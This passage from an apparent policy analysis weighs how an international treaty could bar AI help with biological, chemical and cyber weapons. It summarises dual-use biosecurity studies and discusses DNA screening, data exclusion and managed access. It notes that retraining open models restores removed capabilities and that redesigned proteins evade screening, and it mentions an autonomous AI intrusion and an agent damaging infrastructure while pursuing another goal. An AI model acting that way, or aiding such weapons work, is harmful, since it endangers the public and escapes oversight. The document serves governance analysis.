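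Tests will also go out of date faster than treaties. Gupta and colleagues expect that their scoring rules and cut-offs will need recalibrating as models improve. So the main text of a treaty should state the ban only in words, such as a ban on expert-level help with any step of making or using a weapon, and an annex should specify the volunteers, the baseline and the numbers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already separates its general ban from its lists of chemicals. The baseline should change only by a vote of the parties. Otherwise a developer outside the treaty could loosen the limit for everyone by publishing a model that raised the baseline.

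## Should the ban cover state weapons programmes or only private actors?

A treaty also has to specify whose weapons it covers. A ban limited to non-state actors would require each government to stop its companies' AI systems from helping terrorists and criminals, which is the danger the Seoul ministers described. A full ban would also forbid governments to use AI in their own prohibited weapons programmes. The Beijing scientists leaned towards a full ban.

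For biological and chemical weapons, extending the ban to state programmes would change less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention already outlaw such programmes, with or without AI. The main addition would be a duty on states to stop their companies from helping foreign governments' weapons laboratories, not just gangs or cults.

### Reasons to leave governments out

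People without training may gain the most from AI because they have the least skill to begin with. Novices in Zhang's study improved a great deal on computer-based tasks, but those in Hong's study showed no clear gain in the laboratory. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard, warns that abilities "once limited to state-sponsored programs" are reaching new actors.

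Refusals and account checks also work better against private groups than against states. An August 2026 RAND report found that limits on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Such limits might have no effect on a state, so other governments would have to deter it by convincing it that an attack would do it harm and probably not achieve its aims.

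A ban covering only non-state actors is also easier to negotiate, because no government defends terrorists' access to nerve agents. Even the United States and China share a concern about AI-aided bioweapons, according to analysts in the Taipei Times (2026).

Finally, military sites are hard to inspect. In 1992 Russia promised the United States and the United Kingdom access to its military biological institutes but never granted it, and the institutes were still closed when *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) described them. Such buildings look ordinary from outside, and even inside it is difficult to tell peaceful work from military work, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Smithson also describes how, after the Gulf War of 1990–91, UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden programme and compelled the government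 to admit that it had made biological weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had imposed the inspections. States negotiating a treaty voluntarily would be unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections.

### Reasons to include them

A ban on private actors alone would leave out the most dangerous biological programmes on record. The Soviet programme was "by far the largest and most sophisticated", according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published by the Federation of American Scientists.

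Skilled teams may also gain more than novices from advanced tools. A bioengineering researcher argues in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI already beats experts at some design tasks. Moderately skilled people could use it to change the properties of existing viruses, but they would still need laboratories and supplies, which states have and most terrorists don't.

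The disagreement is about whether AI replaces expertise or adds to it. If AI replaces expertise, novices gain most, and a ban on private actors alone covers most of the danger. If it mainly makes experts faster, well-equipped laboratories gain most, and many of those belong to governments. Zhang's results favour the view that AI replaces expertise and Hong's give it less support, but both trials tested only novices, not trained teams.

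Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its models for research that could support either medicine or biological weapons. Four of the five involved state funding or a state-linked laboratory. In one case, a new model drafted a complete grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. In another, the researcher had only older models, and Anthropic judged their help mostly clerical.

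These cases don't show that any government was building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't check its account. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

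Even if Weber is right, a ban limited to helping non-state actors would probably not apply to most of these cases. A scientist working on a national research grant acts under a state's authority, and so is not a non-state actor as Resolution 1540 defines the term. A company could therefore knowingly help such a scientist without breaking the new treaty, although it might break the older ones.

A ban that covered only non-state actors would also face the objection that it is unfair, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does for setting separate rules for nuclear-weapon states. The ban would formally treat all governments alike, but only a few have companies that build leading AI models. Those few could use the best models in secret military work while the others promised to police their own citizens. Governments that resent the NPT would have good reason to see the ban as the same kind of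 bargain.

### The Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in April 1972. By then its leaders had decided to rebuild their biological weapons programme around genetic engineering, a decision Zilinskas dates to between 1969 and 1971. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, whose nominal civilian status and production of medicines gave it a cover.

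Smithson counted 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected, put the number of staff at about 70,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Both figures rely heavily on insiders' accounts because the official documents remain secret.

The main limit on this programme was scientific knowledge, not money or the treaty. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with the regime's backing, had suppressed genetics for decades, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Leading biologists lobbied for the weapons programme partly because military money would help them catch up. Secrecy probably slowed the work too, since managers told scientists not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. They also told many staff that the research was purely defensive.

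Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-documented private group to have pursued unconventional weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on them. That March, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

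The cult's biological attacks, by contrast, apparently hurt nobody. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, and Bleek summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The man who ran the biological programme had studied virology but had little practical experience with bacteria, and the cult probably never obtained a harmful strain. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that biology takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Aum's leader decided that the Americans had exaggerated bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

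The cult kept trying after each failure, and the police missed an early chance to stop it. They collected samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell, but nobody tested the samples until after the sarin attack.

A good AI adviser might have caught some of Aum's mistakes, but it could not have given members hands-on skill. The Soviet Union had thousands of trained staff and needed newer science, which is closer to what AI design tools offer. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, found that a militarily useful weapon depends on skills built up through experience as well as on money, recipes and equipment. A state can spend years training people, which a cult usually can't do. The two cases therefore suggest that advanced AI would add more to a state's biological weapons programme than to a group like Aum. Aum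 needed no AI for its chemical weapons, so a ban covering only non-state actors would have done little to stop it.

### Whether fear of AI could drive states towards weapons

Another reason to include governments is that they may see each other's AI plans as a threat. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, Nathan Paxton argues that perceptions of AI, more than its actual capabilities, may increase the risk of biological weapons. American politicians and executives call for keeping a lead in AI and shutting China out, while some people in the same debate say AI might end humanity. China's leaders could reasonably find that combination threatening, whatever assurances they receive.

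Paxton relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on how they interpret ambiguous signals and that suspicion in one area of rivalry spreads to others. China might therefore conclude that the United States was more likely to want a biological weapon, and might then reconsider its own position. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and both end up arming.

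The Soviet decision gives this argument some support. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and reporters watched the destruction of the American stockpile. In 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former weapons buildings that the United States was turning into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. But the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing, so their country had to keep up.

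But misperception was only part of the reason. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the Americans had stopped, and he says military intelligence habitually inflated foreign threats to win funding for weapons. If so, better information about the United States might not have changed the decision, because some officials already had that information and preferred the false version.

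Paxton offers no evidence that China has begun to rethink its policy, and he accepts that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable. Lewis (2026) develops this point in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, arguing that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design without removing the reasons not to use them. He overstates his case in claiming that nobody has used biological weapons apart from two small attacks by private groups, since Smithson records that Japan contaminated Soviet water supplies around the time of the Second World War. But he is right that most governments have had strong reasons to avoid such weapons.

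If Paxton is right, a ban on private actors alone would do almost nothing to reassure a rival, because it would not cover the conduct the rival fears. A ban that also covered states would help only if governments could see some sign that others were complying. The Soviet Union saw several such signs from the United States and went ahead with its weapons programme anyway, so a promise alone about AI is unlikely to be enough.

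### Defence, stockpiles and vetted users

Any ban that covers governments needs an exception for biological defence, and the BWC already allows work for protective purposes. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior US officials, wants the government to invest in AI for detecting outbreaks, developing treatments and tracing where a pathogen came from. A ban that stopped this work would make attacks more damaging. But an exception for any work a government calls defensive would also have covered the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Russia now claims was defensive.

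Nuclear weapons need different treatment because the five nuclear-weapon states use computer simulation to check that their warheads still work, and they would reject a treaty that forbade using AI for this lawful work. Negotiators could leave nuclear weapons out of the rules for governments or exempt the stockpiles of states that never promised to forgo them. The exemption would openly repeat the NPT's inequality, but it would still bar the other parties from using AI to build a bomb.

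Vetting users raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic argues that filters can't reliably identify intent in advanced biology, and that the only safe way to offer its most capable models for such research is through trusted-access programmes, in which the developer checks users' identity and work. A terrorist would struggle to pass these checks, but a scientist in a secret state programme might pass easily because they have a genuine post at a research institute. The scientist might not even know what the programme was for. Even after confirming a customer's employer, a company can't check what a ministry does with the results.

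### A clause that covers both groups

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed banning both the use of AI to make biological weapons and companies' letting their users do so, according to Enikos. A fuller clause along these lines might read:

1. No party shall use an AI system to develop, produce, acquire or use a prohibited weapon, or to help anyone else do so.
2. Each party shall require developers to protect their AI systems against giving anyone, including another government, expert-level help with a prohibited weapon.
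3. Prohibited weapons are all biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and any nuclear weapon sought by a private group or by a state that has promised not to have one.
4. Protective, medical and other peaceful work is allowed if its type and scale fit that purpose, the laboratory records how it uses AI, and reviewers from outside the laboratory can inspect the records.
5. Nothing in this treaty permits what another treaty forbids.

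The third paragraph names radiological weapons to close the gap in existing treaties. It leaves out the arsenals of India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT. This is unfair to the states that did join, but a stricter rule would probably keep every nuclear-armed government from signing up.

Suppose a government's biodefence laboratory wants to prepare for a dangerous virus, and a company gives its staff vetted access to an advanced model.

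| What the laboratory does | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| Uses AI to design a vaccine | Allowed |
| Uses AI to predict how the virus might evade the vaccine | Allowed with records and outside review, although the prediction could also help an attacker |
| Makes a small sample of the altered virus to test the vaccine | Doubtful; reviewers would have to decide whether a safer test would do |
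| Makes far more than any test needs, or gives the results to a weapons office | Forbidden |

The sample is the hardest case because the laboratory could be acting honestly and still create something worse than anything in nature. The clause alone can't settle such a case. Reviewers would need biologists who understood the work and had no stake in it, and the government would have to accept a refusal.

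Biopreparat would have passed much of this test on paper. It made real medicines, and many of its staff would have sincerely told reviewers that their work was defensive. Reviewers could have discovered its real purpose only by seeing who at the Ministry of Defence paid for the research and received the results. A government hiding a weapons programme would refuse to reveal this, and its refusal might be other countries' only sign of the programme.

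Including governments in the ban on biological and chemical weapons would still be worthwhile, because the parties to those conventions have already given up the right to have them, and a narrower rule might suggest that they still have it. But the duty to police private developers should not wait for agreement on military inspections. If talks on inspections stall, governments could bring the second paragraph into force first, which would still require companies to guard against helping foreign weapons programmes.

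## Can the ban cover AI models built for biology and chemistry?

A developer can train a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents, but some AI models that scientists use don't take questions in ordinary language. They take part of a protein, a stretch of DNA or a list of chemical properties and return a new protein, genome or molecule. The user doesn't have to state a purpose, and the same output may help make a medicine or a weapon. A ban written for chatbots would either miss these models or, if read literally, forbid a good deal of medical research.

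### How a design tool differs from a chatbot

A biological design tool is an AI model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. Unlike chatbots, which learn mostly from text, these tools learn from DNA and protein sequences and from measurements of what the molecules do. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and the same company's AlphaProteo designs proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Evo 2, a model of whole genomes, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Chemical design tools do similar work with small molecules, proposing candidates and scoring them for properties such as toxicity.

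An amateur can do little with a design tool's output alone, because a DNA sequence in a file is harmless until someone makes the molecule, and many designs fail in the laboratory. But general-purpose AI agents can now operate design tools for people who don't know how to. In a benchmark called ABC-Bench, every agent that researchers tested beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at automating laboratory work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that little research has measured how much these chat interfaces help novices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that contribute materially to biological design, especially when an agent runs them. A treaty with separate rules for chatbots and design tools would also need to cover chatbots that operate design tools.

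Refusing requests makes little sense for a design tool. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that can design antibodies to stick to an influenza protein. Someone could use the same model to make a virus attach more tightly to human cells. Both users would supply protein data and ask for a better fit, so their requests would not reveal their intent.

A developer could instead block certain inputs, such as sequences from dangerous viruses. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have trained some models to refuse queries involving such viruses, but this blocks vaccine designers as well as attackers. In a test called SPIKE-Bench, language models' refusal rates also poorly predicted how risky their protein designs were.

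### Toxic molecules, new viruses and redesigned proteins

In 2022 a group took a model that normally designs drugs and changed its scoring to reward molecules it predicted would be toxic instead of penalising them. In under six hours the model generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design.

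Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. The study showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-discovery model, which is worrying, but it did not show that AI removes the difficulty of producing and spreading a chemical weapon.

In the next experiment, a team led by Brian Hie, of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, gave Evo 2 and its predecessor Evo 1 extra training on Phi X-174, a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) with a genome of only about 5,400 letters. The models proposed around 700,000 designs, and the team built 285 of them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Used A.I. to Design New Viruses*. Sixteen produced working viruses that could kill *E. coli*. A mixture of them also worked against strains that had become resistant to the natural virus, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage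 genomes in the lab* (2026), so the method might lead to treatments for stubborn infections.

The study is easy to mistake for two because the press reported it twice. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* covered the preprint in September 2025, and much of the press presented the result as new when the journal *Science* published it on 6 August 2026.

Sixteen successes from 285 attempts is a good rate for a first try, but it is weak evidence of how well AI could design human viruses. Tom Ellis, a genome engineer at Imperial College London, called the genome in this experiment the easiest to design and make. He estimated that a genome the size of the Covid virus's, which is six times longer, would be around 100 times harder. Other researchers found that Evo 2's working viruses closely resembled known ones. As of September 2026, nobody had published an AI-designed human pathogen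 that worked in the laboratory.

Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University were more pessimistic in a commentary on the study, writing that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI "now exists; the governance to safely steer it does not", according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. For now the ability extends to one very small virus, but they are right that no international rule covers extending it further.

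Researchers usually order DNA from companies that make it, and many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In another study, from 2025, a team led by Microsoft used openly available design tools to produce more than 76,000 altered DNA sequences based on 72 dangerous proteins, and found that four companies' screening systems had trouble flagging them. The team warned the industry confidentially, some vendors updated their software, and detection rose to about 97%, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*, a news aggregator's summary. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they don't know how many of the 3% that still got through would have been harmful.

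### How many tools are dangerous, and how many are open

According to Bengio and colleagues, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Both figures come from the Global Risk Index, which RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. The index assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools and marked 13 of them "Red", for high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The widely quoted 61.5% therefore represents eight of those 13 tools.

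The 57 tools were a shortlist from more than 1,100 found in 76 countries, according to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, so the 23% shouldn't be applied to the whole field. The index also counts availability towards a tool's score, which makes open tools more likely to be marked Red. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed. Outsiders therefore can't check the ratings, although publishing the names would also show attackers which tools to look for.

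Two other findings matter more for a treaty. The index showed no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how easy it was to get, so developers were not keeping the riskier tools under tighter control. Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards, so almost every developer would have to build them from scratch.

### Computing thresholds

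The 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report models trained using more than a set amount of computing power, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The government has since rescinded the order.

A computing-power threshold would cover the largest genome models, whose developers are few and easy to find. It would probably miss most others, because many design tools need only modest computing power and open data. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls it an open question how well computing power indicates a biological model's abilities or risk. The 2022 study needed only a drug-discovery model and a few hours of computing.

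The burden on science would be light if crossing the threshold only meant filing a report, but heavy if negotiators lowered the threshold to catch small models, because the rule would then cover harmless work on crops or soil bacteria. A treaty would need to define which training data count as biological and include any later retraining in the total. Otherwise a developer could add dangerous capabilities to an existing model with a little retraining. Because a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, crossing the threshold should lead to testing rather than a ban.

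### Capability tests

Testing a model directly is better in principle. The INHR/CNAS *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts, and propose safety tests with thresholds based on what a model can do. Fifteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including biosecurity centres at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins.

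The earlier chatbot tests compared people who had AI with people who did not. A design tool needs a different test, which might compare the tool's predictions of dangerous traits, such as a virus's ability to escape immunity, with published results. This requires no new experiments on viruses. It would catch small models as well as large ones, including several of the tools that RAND marked Red.

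Testing whether a model can design something new is harder. The only sure way to learn whether a design works is to make it, and the INHR/CNAS group warns testers not to do this if the result could be truly dangerous. Testers can use computer-based scores instead, but some of these are misleading. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a model can do well on certain tests by using simple features such as a sequence's length, without any useful grasp of biology. A ban with a threshold based on such a test might cover a harmless model.

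Most of the burden would fall on universities, whose small research groups rarely have safety staff. RAND plans an online calculator to help developers assess their own tools, but doesn't intend it as a safety certificate. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues for reviewing risks and benefits before anyone builds a model, which would at least keep a group from spending two years on a model it can't publish.

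A treaty shouldn't use the phrase "expert-level help" for these tools, because no human expert does the same job. It should name specific abilities: predicting or designing changes that make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or escape immunity, treatment or screening. An annex could then set the tests and cutoff scores. Testers would also have to try retraining open models, since an attacker could do the same.

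### Leaving dangerous data out

Evo 2's developers removed viruses that infect humans and similar organisms from its training data. The model then performed poorly on proteins from human viruses, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*.

But other researchers retrained the published model on 110 harmful viruses that infect people, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid virus that escape immunity. Excluding data was unreliable for ESM3, a protein model, even without retraining. Its developers had removed data on hazardous proteins, but when testers gave it partial information about known ones, it reconstructed them in a large fraction of attempts. Scientific American asks whether a model would need influenza data to recreate the 1918 pandemic virus or could work it out from more general data. Nobody seems to know,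 and the second would be harder to guard against.

Leaving data out still makes misuse harder for people who lack the skill to retrain a model. Developers can also use weight locking, which makes retraining less effective, but attackers who understood the method recovered some of the missing abilities.

Excluding data on human viruses from training would hinder the people on whom a biological weapons ban most depends. During the Covid pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict how the virus would escape immunity and to speed up vaccine development, and a model trained without data on human viruses can't do this well. A treaty that required exclusion would need an exemption for licensed laboratories, and their full models would then need their own safeguards.

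Withholding data is a worse fit for chemistry. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers withholding sensitive data from chemical models and lists toxicity among the areas of concern. Drug designers use toxicity data to avoid poisoning patients, so excluding it would make medicines less safe and poisons only slightly harder to find.

### Tiered access to data

Anyone who has the data left out of an open model's training can retrain the model on it, so some proposals would restrict access to the data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND's August 2026 plan for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks recommends protecting biological datasets as well as tools, even though both are contributing to medical advances. With tiered access, ordinary sequences would stay public, but scientists would have to apply for the most sensitive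 datasets, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus escape immunity.

This rule could prevent the kind of retraining that restored some of Evo 2's missing abilities, but only for data that aren't already public. Governments can't recall genomes that thousands of laboratories have downloaded, so the rule would mostly affect new measurements. But new measurements may be more useful to an attacker than genomes, since a genome alone doesn't reveal which changes would make a virus more dangerous.

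Outbreak research would suffer most, because scientists tracking a new virus need to share data within days. The treaty would have to list the restricted types of data, set a deadline for deciding applications for access, and suspend the restrictions on data needed in an emergency. It would also have to say who decides on applications, which would matter to poorer countries that supply samples and then have to ask for the results.

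### Managed access to models

Vetting users, as Anthropic proposes for its most capable models in advanced biology, could also work for design tools. Google DeepMind already limits AlphaProteo to selected researchers. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* lays out a framework for rating a tool's risk, setting levels of access to match, and checking that users are legitimate. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can also log what users do and cut off anyone who behaves suspiciously.

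These checks would stop most strangers but not insiders or, as with chatbots, scientists in secret state programmes. They also would not affect the eight open tools that RAND marked Red.

Managed access would be the most disruptive of these controls for researchers. Biologists publish their models so that others can check and improve them, and students and small companies may struggle to prove that they deserve access. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which reviews British options, describes a rule that would limit unrestricted use of the riskiest tools to researchers with relevant expertise. That expertise can be hard to judge, for example when a physicist has just moved into biology.

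A treaty should therefore reserve managed access for the few tools that fail a capability test. It should require countries to accept each other's vetting, so that a scientist in Nairobi doesn't need separate approval from five governments, and it should let rejected applicants appeal. Even the INHR/CNAS group asks governments only to "consider" whether to limit open release of models trained on large amounts of sensitive data. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also mentions the alternative of strengthening society's defences and accepting that capable tools will spread. Governments will have to do some of this whatever they agree about new tools, because so many are already public.

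### Screening DNA orders

To use an AI-designed virus or protein toxin, someone normally has to turn the design into physical DNA. Screening DNA orders works whether the design came from an open model, a restricted one or a textbook, so it is the only one of these controls that also covers tools already released. The companies that make the DNA can check the customer as well as the sequence. Inglesby and Hanke want the law to require this screening instead of relying on voluntary safeguards.

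The 2025 study exposed a weakness in most systems, which look for resemblance to known dangers. Software that also predicts what a sequence would do could catch more redesigned proteins. Each company also sees only its own orders, so it can miss a buyer who uses several suppliers. If customers make DNA on benchtop machines in their laboratories, an outside company might never see the sequence.

Most scientists would hardly notice screening. Delays would mainly affect those who study dangerous pathogens, often to develop vaccines, and drug companies would worry about revealing secret designs. A system called SecureDNA reduces that risk by comparing orders with a database of hazards while keeping each side's data hidden from the other.

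Lewis doubts that an international agreement on AI and biological weapons is realistic, and argues that it is hard to design controls in this area that aren't unnecessarily restrictive. He recalls that earlier efforts considered restricting breweries, since brewing equipment can also produce weapons. This objection is strong against broad limits on models or equipment but weaker against screening, which stops an order only when the sequence or the customer raises concern.

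A screening clause would need to bind every DNA supplier and manufacturer of benchtop DNA synthesis machines in each member state. It should set a common definition of dangerous sequences, require suppliers to share records of suspicious orders, and oblige governments to test screening systems regularly with new AI-designed sequences. If one country with a large DNA industry stayed out, buyers could order from there. A government weapons laboratory could make its own DNA, so the clause would mainly protect against private groups.

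### The controls applied to the experiments

No single control would have prevented or detected all three of the risky results above. The table gives a rough judgement of each control.

| Control | Toxic molecules, 2022 | Retraining Evo 2 on human viruses | Redesigned proteins, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Probably not | Only if later training counted | Probably not |
| Capability test | Only if testers reversed the scoring | Only if testers tried retraining | Possibly, if the test covered evasion of screening |
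| Leaving data out | No, because drug designers need toxicity data | No; the developers had done this | Unreliable, judging by ESM3 |
| Tiered access to data | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the virus data had not been public | Unlikely, because the original proteins were known |
| Managed access to models | Probably not, because drug researchers would pass the checks | Yes, if the developers had not published the model | Only if the tools had not been open |
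| DNA screening | No, because the molecules are not made from DNA | Only once someone ordered the DNA | Mostly, after the updates |

A ban is hard to apply to chemistry models because any model that can predict toxicity well enough to avoid it can also help someone seek it. Chemical weapons also don't require a DNA order that a supplier could screen. Suppliers already watch for purchases of ingredients under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, but a new molecule may need only ordinary ingredients. For chemical tools, a treaty would do better to punish anyone who uses a model to develop a weapon, as the convention already requires its parties to do, than to restrict the models.

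For biology, compulsory DNA screening should come first, since it has the widest reach and burdens researchers least. Capability tests for new tools could follow, with managed access for tools that fail.

Diplomats have noticed the phage study. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, cited recent reports of AI-designed viruses when he opened its ninth session on 17 August 2026, according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026). He warned that governance might not keep up with such advances. He wanted the 2027 review conference to be able to act on the group's decisions at once, since the next one is not due until 2032. Delegations then declined to confirm some paragraphs they had already agreed informally. Meyer told them to go home and consider whether they wanted "to be serious", and adjourned early.

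## Which international rules already apply to AI-enabled cyberattacks?

No treaty bans cyberattack tools the way the chemical and biological weapons conventions ban those weapons. A government may lawfully write, buy or store malicious code, and some do. International law restricts how they use it, and two cybercrime treaties require their parties to punish some of the private individuals who make or use such tools. The remaining agreements, on responsible behaviour, exports and the trade in hacking tools, are not legally binding. Negotiators wrote most of these texts before AI could run an attack.

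### Four UN norms

In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty governments recommended eleven norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by them. In 2021 another group explained each norm in more detail. Four of the norms matter most for AI.

Under one UN norm, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" in cyberspace. In law, only a state or an international organisation can commit such an act. A ransomware gang acting on its own commits a crime, but on a strict reading the norm does not cover it. The UN experts who reviewed the norm in 2021 took the broader view that private groups count too, which makes more sense in practice. They expected a state that learns of an attack from its territory to take reasonable steps to stop it, but not to monitor everything online.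 A government whose companies build AI models would therefore be expected to respond to a warning, but not to look for misuse.

Under another norm, reprinted in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure "contrary to its obligations under international law". The norm therefore covers only what the law already forbids. Because the damage must be intentional, the norm is also a poor fit for an AI agent that shuts down a water plant while pursuing some other goal. It would clearly cover a government that knowingly gave a gang an AI model for attacking power stations.

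States should also try to prevent the spread of "malicious ICT tools and techniques". (ICT, or information and communications technology, is the UN's usual term for cyber.) This norm comes closest to a ban on AI help. A chatbot that someone has retrained to write ransomware is a malicious tool, but it is hard to call a general-purpose chatbot one. The norm contains no test for the many systems in between, such as agents sold for testing a network's defences.

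Under the last of the four norms, states should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly and should share remedies. AI models can now find such flaws quickly, so it matters more than it did in 2015 whether the software's maker or a criminal learns of them first. But governments are only expected to "encourage" reporting, and they remain free to keep a flaw secret for their own spies.

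### What "voluntary" means

A government does not break the law by ignoring a norm. The victim may protest, name the culprit publicly, expel diplomats or stop trading. It may not claim compensation or take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that the law permits in response to a violation. In the 2025 UN text, states agreed that the norms do not limit or prohibit action that international law otherwise allows, so the norm on malicious tools does not make a lawful export unlawful.

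The 2021 experts listed the norm on territory among the voluntary norms, and governments still disagree about whether a binding version exists alongside it. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that the norm applies an existing customary duty and that the experts explicitly confirmed this, which overstates what they did.

### Binding law on governments

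Governments agree that the UN Charter applies online. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force, and an AI-run operation that wrecked a dam and killed people would count as force just as a bomb would. The rule of non-intervention forbids coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself, such as its elections. The law on operations that involve neither force nor coercion is disputed. Many states accept that these smaller intrusions can violate sovereignty as a separate rule, but the United Kingdom denies that such a rule exists. The 2025 text says only that such conduct may break the law "depending on the circumstances".

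These rules apply in much the same way whether a person or an AI system carries out the attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports that at a November 2025 workshop on military cyber operations, some experts argued that AI changes the degree of cyber operations and not their kind, so existing law is generally sufficient. Others warned that the scale of attacks might soon exceed what states can handle. Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon argue that existing legal frameworks were not designed for autonomous cyber agents, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *In Foreign Affairs*. The experts who consider existing law sufficient are right about what governments do themselves, because rules on force and intervention depend mainly on effects. Rosen and Kraprayoon have a stronger case when the attacker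 is private or when nobody ordered the attack.

There is much less binding law on helping others to attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contra rebels, but not by funding them. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but unofficial study by international lawyers, likewise concludes that a government uses force if it gives an armed group malware, and training in how to use it, for attacks that would themselves amount to force. The same reasoning would cover an AI agent that a government had prepared for the group. It would not cover help with theft or extortion, the aims of most cybercriminals.

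### AI at the UN in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, a UN working group open to all member states adopted its final report by consensus. In the chapter on threats, states agreed that technologies are neutral in themselves, that language models had made malicious activity easier to start, and that AI systems and their training data need protecting. The chapters on norms and international law do not mention AI, so governments described the danger without agreeing how to respond to it.

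They were a little more specific about commercial hacking tools. Some proposed steps to ensure that the development, sale, export and use of these tools comply with international law. They also insisted that controls should not stop states, especially developing countries, from getting the tools for lawful purposes. On new binding rules, they agreed to keep considering whether existing law has gaps.

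The working group's successor is the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that the General Assembly set up by resolution 80/16. It covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity development, meets annually and will be reviewed in 2030, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. Its first full meeting opened on 20 July 2026, four days after Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into it.

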